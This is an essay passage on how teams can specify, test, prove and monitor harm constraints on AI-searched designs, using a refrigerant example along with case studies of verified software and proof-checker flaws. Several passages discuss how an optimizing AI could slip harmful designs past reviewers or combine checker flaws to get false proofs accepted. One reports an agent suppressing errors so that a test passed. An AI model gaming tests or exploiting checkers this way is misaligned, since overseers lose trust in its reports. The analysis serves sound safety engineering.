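The option that takes the least work is to write the constraint as a sentence in plain language, such as "the refrigerant must not break down into anything that lasts for decades outdoors", and have people or AI models check each design against it. This guarantees nothing, because a reviewer can misread the rule or miss a violation, but the experiment with 21 known software bugs suggests that it can help a lot.

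In that experiment, from December 2026, Claude Mythos 5 found 21 bugs using informal correctness proofs when researchers supplied the violated rule, and 8 when they did not. Using code review, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without it. According to Help Net Security, nine of the bugs were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png and four in two compression programs. The model received the faulty source code but not the fix. It had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. Researchers counted a bug as found if an input made the faulty and repaired programs behave differently.

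An informal proof is a written argument that the code is correct, and no proof checker examines it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) also covers two more elaborate methods, which did much worse. Model-assisted fuzzing found one bug with the rule and none without it. Symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a violation, also found none without the rule. With the rule, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

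So a team should probably write down every harm it suspects, even those it never expects to formalize. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes a similar gap when five models reviewed their own code. The models caught 13% of serious production failures unprompted, and all of them when asked the right question.

But finding known bugs is easier than showing that none remain. Even if the 21 bugs were typical, finding all of them shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least 87%.

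The results are a poor guide to physical designs. Source code largely determines what a program does, and the model could test a suspicion by running the program on an input. But a molecule's effect on the liver depends on the liver as well as the molecule's structure, and one test for chronic toxicity can take years, so a reviewer who knows exactly which harm to look for may still have no way to find it.

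Reviewers, like repeated laboratory tests, are vulnerable to a persistent search. If a reviewer misses one harmful design in ten and the AI submits ten harmful designs, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule as a short program and describes the inputs for which it should hold. A tool then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the refrigerant, the inputs could be simulated leaks into rooms of different sizes and temperatures, and the rule could be that a spark never starts a fire.

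A failed test gives the team a specific counterexample to examine. If every test passes, the team has only statistical evidence. After n random tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so after 3,000 passes the bound is about one in 1,000. The bound holds only if real leaks resemble the simulated ones, and random tests can easily miss a rare combination of conditions. Years of random testing missed the image-decoder bug, which appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes.

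Developers often struggle to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, inferred properties, tested them and wrote 984 bug reports. Two researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. At the 56% rate, each valid bug cost about $10. One was in the numerical library NumPy, where a function returned negative samples from a distribution that has only positive values.

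The 56% may be somewhat high for the full set, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports before sampling. The reviewers also disagreed often before they discussed their verdicts (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Ranking the reports helped, since 18 of the 21 that received top marks in a later AI scoring were valid.

Some false alarms came from properties that seemed obvious. The agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday, and reported a bug when it sometimes returned another day for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because the calendars differ. The researchers' later account, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, concludes that only maintainers can decide which property is correct when their code depends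 on an unstated assumption. Likewise, a refrigerant team has to decide how much toxicity is acceptable before an AI can write a useful test.

A property can also be too weak, like the incomplete specifications for sorting a list, and a badly written test can hide errors. In one run, the agent wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors, so the test passed. When it reviewed its work, it removed the wrapper and found a real bug.

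An agent told which method to use may still use it badly. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (August 2026), Luu asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to write a decompression program using various methods. Agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties, and agents told to use property-based testing often checked trivial ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra did better. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu found that several property-based testing libraries now led to useful tests, though 25 runs per method on the hardest task were too few to rank the methods. Someone should still read the properties before relying on a passing result.

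Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system in which an AI writes rules for a program, and a fuzzer then favours inputs that come close to breaking them instead of choosing inputs purely at random. On two benchmarks, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI bug-finding systems. A refrigerant team could similarly start with the simulated leaks that come closest to ignition and vary those.

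### A monitor during use

A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and responds when it breaks a rule. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that compares the logs of a running system with the behaviour its formal specification allows. An air conditioner could have a leak sensor that stops the compressor and starts a fan before the gas reaches a flammable concentration.

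A monitor can catch only violations that its sensors can measure, and only after they begin. It may take only a few weeks of specialist work, but every unit needs a sensor, and sensors break. Monitoring helps only if someone can still prevent the damage. By the time atmospheric measurements reveal a persistent breakdown product, years of leaks may already have spread it around the world. Monitoring therefore suits flammability much better than the other four harms.

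### Conservative rules and what they exclude

The ban on chlorine and bromine is a conservative rule with a complete proof. Let A be the set of designs that don't harm the ozone layer and C the set that the rule allows. The rule is conservative if every design in C is also in A. Proving that a design is in C then excludes the harm as reliably as a proof about the atmosphere would. But the AI can choose only from C, so its best design may be worse than the best in A.

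Suppose a ban on all chlorinated molecules takes one week of work, while an exact constraint that exempts the harmless ones takes six. If a week of work is worth 5 points, the ban saves 25 points, so it is the better choice unless it reduces the value of the design by more than 25 points.

R-1233zd(E), a refrigerant used in large chillers, is one such molecule. It contains a chlorine atom but breaks down within weeks, so it does very little damage to the ozone layer. It is also nonflammable and causes little warming. A team designing fluids for large chillers would lose a strong candidate to the ban. A team working on household refrigerators would lose less, because this fluid suits large low-pressure machines.

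Before asking for any proofs, the team can estimate the loss by running the search with and without the ban. If the best design has no chlorine or bromine, the ban doesn't reduce performance. If a chlorinated molecule performs much better than the best design the ban allows, the team can check whether it is one of the harmless ones and then decide whether an exception is worth five more weeks.

Several conservative rules together can leave no usable design, even if each seems reasonable alone. A rule can also turn out not to be conservative. For example, the ban leaves out iodine, which also destroys ozone, because iodine compounds generally break down before they reach the ozone layer.

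### A proof over a simplified model

A team can also prove the constraint it wants, but in a model that leaves out much of the world. When AWS changed its storage service S3 so that a read always returns the latest write, engineers modelled the new protocol in P, a language for describing systems as machines that exchange messages. They then used model checking, in which a program searches the model's possible states for violations. Brooker and Desai report that this removed several design errors early in development. Category Labs says the blockchain proof that took people four weeks also covered a model of the system.

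The guarantee covers everything the model can do, but fails if the real system does something the model can't. For the warming constraint, the team could treat the atmosphere as one well-mixed box in which a single reaction removes the gas. This might take two weeks instead of six. If the box always overestimates how long the gas lasts, the result is another conservative rule. If it sometimes underestimates, the proof is still exact but the lifetime it uses is approximate, so the team should leave a margin below the limit.

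Formalizing a requirement can be useful even if the proof fails. Dordowsky (2015), in *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C*, formalized the requirements for a temperature monitor in a military helicopter's sensor system. Some proof attempts ran out of time, but the work exposed two faults in the plain-language text. The text was misleading about how many times in a row the two thermometers could disagree before the program reported an error, and unclear about which temperature the program should record after that. The code was correct in both cases.

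The translation also carried over an omission from the original requirements. The program was supposed to leave a status variable unchanged in some situations, but neither version required this, so a program that changed the variable could have satisfied both.

### Choosing a treatment for each harm

The knapsack calculation still works if the team chooses at most one treatment for each harm and subtracts any loss in the design's value. The table gives invented figures for chronic toxicity. The conservative rule allows only chemical families with long safety records, and the partial proof covers only liver damage.

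| Treatment for chronic toxicity | Weeks | Expected loss removed | Design value lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule for reviewers | 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Property-based tests on a simulator | 3 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Health monitoring of technicians | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Conservative rule | 5 | 64 | 30 | 34 |
| Partial proof | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Full proof | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With 20 weeks and fixed probabilities, the team's best set used to be the other four constraints, which take 15 weeks and remove 120 points. If the five spare weeks have no other use, the team can now add the conservative rule and raise the total to 154. The tests would be better if the rule reduced the design's value by more than 36 points.

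Skipping only the proof saves little time, because proving and repairing take about a quarter of the 35 weeks. Modelling less of the world saves much more, and reviewers, conservative rules and partial proofs all allow this. Tests save time mainly if the team already has a simulator.

AWS combines many of these methods. Brooker and Desai describe how it uses random testing, simulation and deliberately injected faults across its services, and reserves proof for cases where the other methods aren't enough, such as critical security boundaries. Two examples are Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, and Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines separate from the host computer.

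Engineers tested a storage component of S3 by writing a much simpler program with the same interface, running random sequences of operations on both, and checking that the stored data matched. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* states that this approach gives weaker guarantees than full verification in return for light, automatic checks.

AWS also reuses its formal specifications. The same specification can guide model checking, supply correct answers for tests and define what a monitor should detect. A refrigerant team that formalizes the flammability constraint could likewise use it to test simulated leaks and set the leak sensor's threshold.

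Safety standards already determine part of this choice. In aviation, DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E by the worst effect a failure could have, from catastrophic to none. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D 26, and level E none. Formal methods are one permitted way to meet some of them. By contrast, Dordowsky notes that the Common Criteria for computer security require formal methods at their two highest levels.

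For cars, ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether people can avoid the harm). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or no special level. This is equivalent to adding the three ratings, where the maximum total of 10 gives level D and 9 gives level C. The standard recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D, but less strongly than inspection.

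Setting the level before anyone estimates the work makes it harder for a team to excuse itself from a difficult requirement. But under the aviation approach, the breakdown product would get little attention because its severity is low, even though its expected loss is higher than that of ozone depletion. The automotive approach includes more factors but still omits how likely the fault is. Neither approach covers what to do if the required work exceeds the team's budget. Dordowsky recommended that a medium-sized company use the tools in the study only for highly safety-critical software, and only in the parts that need extra scrutiny.

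### Whether formal specification deserves the effort

Some critics think specialists should spend much less time on formal specifications of the physical world. One of them, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, the testing library that the Python agent used, and worked on that study. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and points out that errors can enter at each step. Hypothesis tests an implementation directly against properties, without a full specification.

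In a talk, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time on direct threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software as part of a portfolio, and mainly complains that many papers claim too much.

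Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can specify the most serious harms well enough to prove anything useful about them. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the guarantee covered only the program's internal behaviour. By one analysis that Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating trillions of cells for years. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of this kind.

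Ammann, a co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", replied to both that a model can be useful without being exact, provided it errs on the safe side. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the outer membrane of a human cell and show that none of the viral proteins can get the virus through. This wouldn't require simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as the ozone ban rejects harmless chlorinated molecules.

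Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood fields such as electrical grids but not chatbots. To handle errors in the model, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor that switches the system to a safer mode when observations depart from predictions. Hatfield-Dodds responded that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee, and asked for a demonstration. Calling monitoring pointless is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor tests whether the model still fits. The request for a demonstration is harder to answer, because the 123 verified libraries show that AI can produce proofs at scale, but those proofs cover software on a modelled processor, where the rules are already known.

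A refrigerant team has to do some threat modelling, since its list of suspected harms is a simple threat model. Whether to go further depends on the harm. Ammann's approach works well for ozone, because the team can use one structural rule instead of modelling the atmosphere. Chronic toxicity fits Dickson's objection better, because the team has no single point at which to check for it. A single check at the membrane may be enough for a virus, which has to get into a cell before it can infect anyone, but small molecules can pass through membranes without binding to any protein and then do damage in many different ways.

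## Risk that remains from constraints left out

With 15 weeks, the refrigerant team can prove every constraint except the one on chronic toxicity. After the checker has accepted all four proofs, the design can still do harm in any of these ways:

- It has a harm that the team listed but didn't specify, such as chronic toxicity.
- It satisfies a constraint that isn't faithful, and so causes the harm that the constraint was meant to exclude.
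- It satisfies a constraint only in the world model, which is wrong about the real world, or the checker has accepted a false proof.
- It has a harm that nobody listed.

The residual risk is the expected loss from all four together. The team can calculate the loss from omitted and unfaithful constraints from figures it already has. Suppose each proved constraint removes 90% of the expected loss from its harm. The table uses the higher chances of flammability and a persistent breakdown product that result from the warming constraint.

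| Harm | Expected loss without its own constraint | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 30 | 3 |
| Warming | 48 | 4.8 |
| Flammability | 18 | 1.8 |
| Persistent breakdown product | 64 | 6.4 |
| Chronic toxicity (not specified) | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | 96 |

The 15 weeks of work reduce the expected loss by 104 points, from 200 without any constraints to 96. Toxicity accounts for 80 of the remaining points, and the harms covered by the four proved constraints account for the other 16.

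The 90% is a guess. If the constraints removed only half of the expected loss, the four proved harms would leave 80 points, as much as toxicity. This could happen, since the CLEVER audit found mistakes in half of the specifications people had written. Checking the existing constraints further may therefore be a better use of time than adding another. If a week of checking raised the 90% to 95%, it would remove 8 points, while the toxicity constraint removes at most 4 points per week.

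An error in the world model can make several constraints fail at once. The warming and breakdown-product constraints rely on some of the same atmospheric reactions. A 5% chance that a mistake in modeling those reactions makes both constraints useless adds about 5 percentage points to the remaining risk. A flaw in the checker could be worse, because an AI that can get any proof accepted can return the design it would have chosen without constraints. A 1% chance of that adds about 1 point. These two percentages are also invented, but software projects give some evidence of which failures are common.

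### Where verified systems have failed

By April 2026, ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in the language Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by a Claude agent. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran 105.8 million tests and found no memory flaw in the verified code.

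It did find two faults elsewhere. A 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the archive parser run out of memory and crash. No theorems had been proved about the parser. A similar file caused a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every Lean program relies on. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size, and for a request close to 2⁶⁴ bytes the sum wraps around to about 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a tiny buffer.

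The proofs may not be the only reason for the clean result. The tests found no memory corruption in the parser's own code either, probably because Lean prevents most such errors in any program.

CompCert, a C compiler with verified optimizations, is a better comparison because researchers tested it alongside unverified compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

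In CompCert, six of these errors were in the unverified front end. Two further bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a number in one instruction. As a result, the compiler could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, caught the mistake.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six CPU-years of testing. Their generated test programs contained no strings, floating-point arithmetic or recursion, so the result doesn't extend to programs that use them.

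Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols, whereas known bugs in comparable unverified systems included many protocol errors.

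Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk. For example, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

Another three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made its prover crash, and the build tool treated the crash as success, so it reported that any program was correct, even one that asserted a falsehood. The last two bugs were in specifications. In one, a Chapar test program checked a condition that was always true at that point, so the check could never fail.

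| Source of the fault | lean-zip | CompCert | Distributed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code around it | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Specification | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Processor model, runtime or verification tools | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The CompCert column leaves out a few crashes whose source the paper doesn't give. Of the 26 faults in the table, 18 were in code the proofs didn't cover. Proofs about a refrigerant have a similar gap. They cover a pure fluid, but a factory will deliver one with traces of other compounds, and technicians will mix it with oil.

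These counts are much weaker evidence about harms that nobody listed. The researchers mostly looked for crashes, wrong results and memory errors, which every software tester knows to check for. A verified program that caused an unfamiliar kind of damage would have passed their tests.

### What the seL4 proofs exclude

*What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, take for granted. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware works and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. seL4's developers argue that such a list is useful because people can examine a few specific assumptions much more easily than thousands of lines of code.

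The proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. This assumption is known to be false because the model doesn't represent time, as Klein and colleagues note. A program can signal a secret by changing what is in the processor's cache, which affects how fast another program runs, and the proof can't exclude such leaks.

Closing this gap has taken years, and Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that work on a proof against timing leaks is still under way. To prevent leaks, the kernel has to divide each piece of hidden processor state between programs or clear it when switching between them. Part of the difficulty is that the x86 and ARM processors researchers tested had no way to clear some of that state, so the kernel couldn't close every channel. A research processor built with ETH Zürich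 now has the missing features. Some harm constraints may likewise be impossible to prove until somebody changes the equipment.

Sison describes another gap, between what developers expect from reading seL4's reference manual and what the proofs establish. The kernel has been proved to follow its formal specification, but nobody had proved that the specification provides everything the manual describes, although proofs for some important cases were almost complete in 2026. Until such proofs exist, people who have heard that seL4 is verified may rely on behaviour that no theorem covers.

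### When the checker accepts a false proof

A proof checker is small, so errors in it should be rare, but Lean's developers fixed two in one week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A malicious program could use that error to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the checker, where it already had easier ways to do so.

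The second case was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's checker and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it (Openwall, 2026). On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a flaw in Lean's checker. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which also mentions that Kumar used AI to produce the disproof.

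According to Lean, Kumar's proof exploited one flaw in Lean's checker and an unrelated one in nanoda, another checker. This weakens the usual argument for using a second checker. If each of two checkers has an independent 1% chance of accepting a given false proof, both will accept it one time in 10,000. That calculation applies to honest mistakes, but an AI that keeps searching until both checkers accept can look for a flaw in each and combine them. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects AI to keep finding such flaws.

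Errors can also arise outside the checker's core. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that exploited Lean's function for extracting part of a text string. The security firm found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Independent checkers still help a lot. Lean's checker has been written in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too long for people to check by reading.

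Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just proposed four questions for such cases: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Riemann proof passed all four tests, and every checker accepted it. The first question was unusually easy because Lean's mathematics library already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis, written by someone other than Alpöge. A refrigerant team can answer the other three questions in the same way, but it has to write its own statement of "not chronically toxic".

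### Estimating how many harms nobody listed

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software inspectors have used the same method, called capture-recapture, since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

Suppose two teams separately list the harms that a complete air conditioner could cause. One lists 12 and the other lists 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12 harms. If it also found half of all the harms, there are 20. In general, the estimate is

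N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of harms on both. The teams have 16 different harms between them, so about 4 remain unlisted.

The formula assumes that every harm is equally easy to think of. Suppose instead that 6 harms are obvious to everyone and 24 are obscure. The first team lists the obvious ones plus 6 obscure ones, and the second lists the obvious ones plus 4 obscure ones. If the teams come up with obscure harms at random, there is a 29% chance that they have no obscure harms in common. In that case, the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is again 20, but there are 30 harms and 14 remain unlisted.

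*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects, which NASA software professionals had inspected. Their estimates of the number of defects tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the shortfall could be large. For four or more, the researchers recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. So it would be better to have several people write lists alone than work as two teams.

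The two hospital groups that analysed the same antibiotic process provide a rough check. Each listed 50 failures, with 17 in common, so the formula gives about 147 in total. The groups had found 83 of these, or 56%. Their lists covered a similar share of later incidents, 13 of 22, or 59%. But a single missing item, omitted doses, accounted for most of the nine incidents they didn't cover. The formula estimates how many items are missing, but can't show whether one of them is the most common problem.

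The method can also overestimate. If the two air-conditioner teams describe one shared harm in different words and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimate rises to 24. Someone has to match the lists carefully before counting the overlap.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, suits a stream of observations better than a pair of lists. If n observations include f₁ kinds that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about f₁/n. If inspectors examine designs from the search and record 50 cases of harm, including 4 kinds that they have seen only once, the chance that the next case is a new kind is about 4/50, or 8%. This probability can be small even if many rare kinds of harm exist, and it doesn't depend on how severe they are.

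### Altering a design to find gaps in the specification

Engineers can look for missing constraints more directly by altering a design and checking whether any existing constraint fails. In *Qualification of Formal Properties for Productive Automotive Microcontroller Verification*, Busch describes how the chip maker Infineon did this. Software changes one small piece of a chip design at a time, and a tool tries again to prove the properties that held before the change. If they all still hold, none of them depends on that piece, and the engineers may have forgotten to specify something.

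In Busch's example, a design has 10,000 places to change and 100 properties, each of which takes five minutes to check. Testing every combination takes almost 10 years of computing. If the tool always tries the right property first, the testing takes 34 days. Infineon therefore put much of its effort into choosing which property to try next.

Fonseca and colleagues used a similar test on IronFleet. Its servers carried out each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also built a tool that made such changes at random. In three functions, it needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the protection and still passed.

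A refrigerant team could take an accepted molecule, swap an atom or lengthen a chain, and check whether any constraint rejects the result. For example, replacing a fluorine atom with iodine doesn't violate the ban on chlorine and bromine. When no constraint rejects a change, a chemist would have to decide whether it matters. The test would produce many false alarms, because many changes to a molecule are harmless, whereas most changes to a program's code break something.

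Testing the constraints on altered molecules can also miss entire categories of harm. The constraints might reject every altered molecule because of warming or flammability, so the test shows no gap even though no constraint covers toxicity.

### Why a design search can make these estimates too low

These methods estimate how much is missing from a list or specification, but the team also needs to know how likely the chosen design is to cause a harm that was left out. Harm coupling can make this far more likely than one would expect from the estimated number of missing harms.

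Suppose four harms remain unlisted and each occurs in 2% of the designs that satisfy the constraints. A design picked at random from these has an 8% chance of having at least one of the harms. If all four are coupled to efficiency, each might occur in 30% of the most efficient designs, and a design picked from that group would have a 76% chance of having at least one. If each harm would cause a loss of 100 points and no later check would catch it, the expected loss rises from 8 points to 120, which is more than the 96 points the team calculated for the harms it had listed.

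The assumption that later checks miss the harm is reasonable, because laboratories rarely test for something nobody suspects. Each new constraint also excludes some designs that have a listed harm, so the designs left in the search differ mainly in ways nobody has examined.

Good-Turing estimates also assume that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. But if inspectors collected their 50 cases before the team added the warming constraint, the search may now be returning a different chemical family with different harms.

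The team can reduce the error by sampling only the leading designs from a search run with all the final constraints. It can then show these designs to toxicologists and atmospheric chemists who haven't seen the list of constraints, and ask what worries them. The list is too short if they mention several harms that aren't on it.

If they mention none, that is weaker evidence. In 1930, two teams of chemists listing the harms of chlorofluorocarbons could not have included ozone depletion, because nobody yet knew about it. Their lists might have agreed perfectly, in which case the capture-recapture estimate of missing harms would have been zero.

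### Whether every specification of harm must be incomplete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible in principle. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone is about the true classification before reading the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that, whenever harm is defined outside the specification,

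I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch has two steps. Because O is external, it contains information that the specification lacks. If the two sides were equal, the specification would determine O completely, which contradicts the first step.

The first step assumes the conclusion, because something external can still be fully described. If someone tosses a coin in another room and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note, but the note removes all uncertainty about the toss. Information theory guarantees only that the mutual information I(O; I) can't exceed the entropy H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification settles every case.

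*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) bases the result partly on the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source. This doesn't prove the strict inequality, because processing doesn't always lose information. Proving it requires a separate argument that some harm is impossible to specify precisely.

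For some harms, people disagree about what counts as harm, and adding detail to the specification will not resolve a disagreement about values. Young gives the example of an AI system for medical triage that must choose between one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. This problem applies much less to ozone depletion, where people agree on the harm and the remaining questions are about chemistry.

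A more practical objection is that safety doesn't require complete information. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger. Suppose half of all designs are harmful, and a conservative constraint accepts only a tenth of all designs, every one of them harmless. No harmful design gets through, but the ratio is only about 0.11 because the constraint also rejects most of the harmless designs. A constraint that rejected every design would be perfectly safe, though useless, and its ratio would be zero.

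The theorem gives a refrigerant team little reason to expect gaps in its list of constraints, but the history of chlorofluorocarbons gives it a better one. Young's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on the theorem either, is to add physical limits on what a system can do, such as its speed, force or reach. These limits work like a circuit breaker, whatever the software commands.

### Keeping a register of what the proofs don't cover

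Whoever decides whether to use the refrigerant needs to know what the four proofs leave out. The team can record this in a register. Using the figures from the start of this section, it might look like this:

| Gap | Reason | Expected loss | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic toxicity has no constraint | It would take 20 weeks | 80 | A related compound proves toxic, or somebody publishes an accepted model |
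| The ozone constraint covers only chlorine and bromine | Other elements rarely reach the ozone layer | 3 | The search returns a molecule with iodine |
| The warming and breakdown-product constraints rely on estimated reaction rates | Nobody has measured all of them | 11.2 | Measurements differ from the estimates |
| The flammability constraint assumes a pure fluid | Mixtures need a larger model | 1.8 | The manufacturer adds oil or a stabilizer |
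| Harms that nobody listed | Unknown | Not estimated | An incident matches no other row |

The last row should stay even though it has no number, because without it a reader could mistake the 96 points for the whole risk.

Software projects already keep partial registers. seL4 has a file of known caveats that lists which versions of the kernel lack which proofs. IronFleet's developers knew that their specification didn't require each request to run only once, but they didn't add a comment about this to the code until Fonseca and colleagues reported it. Before then, users had no easy way to find out. The team should therefore make the register available wherever it advertises its proofs.

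Some triggers can be numerical. If a toxicity constraint would remove 90% of the expected loss, it is worth 72 points. At 5 points per week of work, it becomes worth writing if it takes less than 14.4 weeks, or if the probability of toxicity rises above about 0.28. Even if AI did nearly all of the proving and repair, the constraint would still take almost 16 weeks, so better AI provers alone wouldn't justify it, but a faster way to model toxicity could. Writing these thresholds down in advance makes it harder for a team to explain away bad news later.

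A team also needs a rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So far, the example has counted a constraint as worthwhile only if it removes more loss than the same work could avert elsewhere. British safety law is stricter, requiring employers to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The toxicity constraint takes work worth 100 points to remove 72 points of loss. That is not grossly disproportionate, so under a similar rule the team would probably have to write the constraint or find equally good protection. The stricter rule makes sense here because the firm saves the work while technicians and customers bear the risk. For the same reason, someone outside the design team should approve the register.

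### Limiting how widely people use the design

The team can also limit the damage by releasing the refrigerant gradually, starting with a tenth of the planned machines. Suppose the loss from each harm is proportional to the number of machines. There is a 10% chance that the refrigerant is toxic and has passed the earlier tests, in which case a full release causes a loss of 800. The expected loss from a full release is therefore 80. If the smaller release has an even chance of revealing the toxicity in time, a toxic refrigerant causes a loss of 80 when it is caught and 800 when it isn't, so the expected loss falls to 44.

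This limit on use removes 36 points without anyone defining toxicity. It also works against harms that nobody has listed, as long as they grow with the number of machines and somebody notices them. The other treatments don't do this reliably, because tests, monitors and constraints all start from some idea of what might go wrong.

The trial has to last long enough for the harm to appear. If organ damage takes ten years to develop, a two-year trial will reveal very little. Health checks for early signs of damage can shorten the wait, but only for damage that doctors know to look for. A gas that stays in the environment keeps doing harm after the trial ends, so the team should limit the total amount released as well as the number of machines, and recover the fluid from any machine it withdraws.
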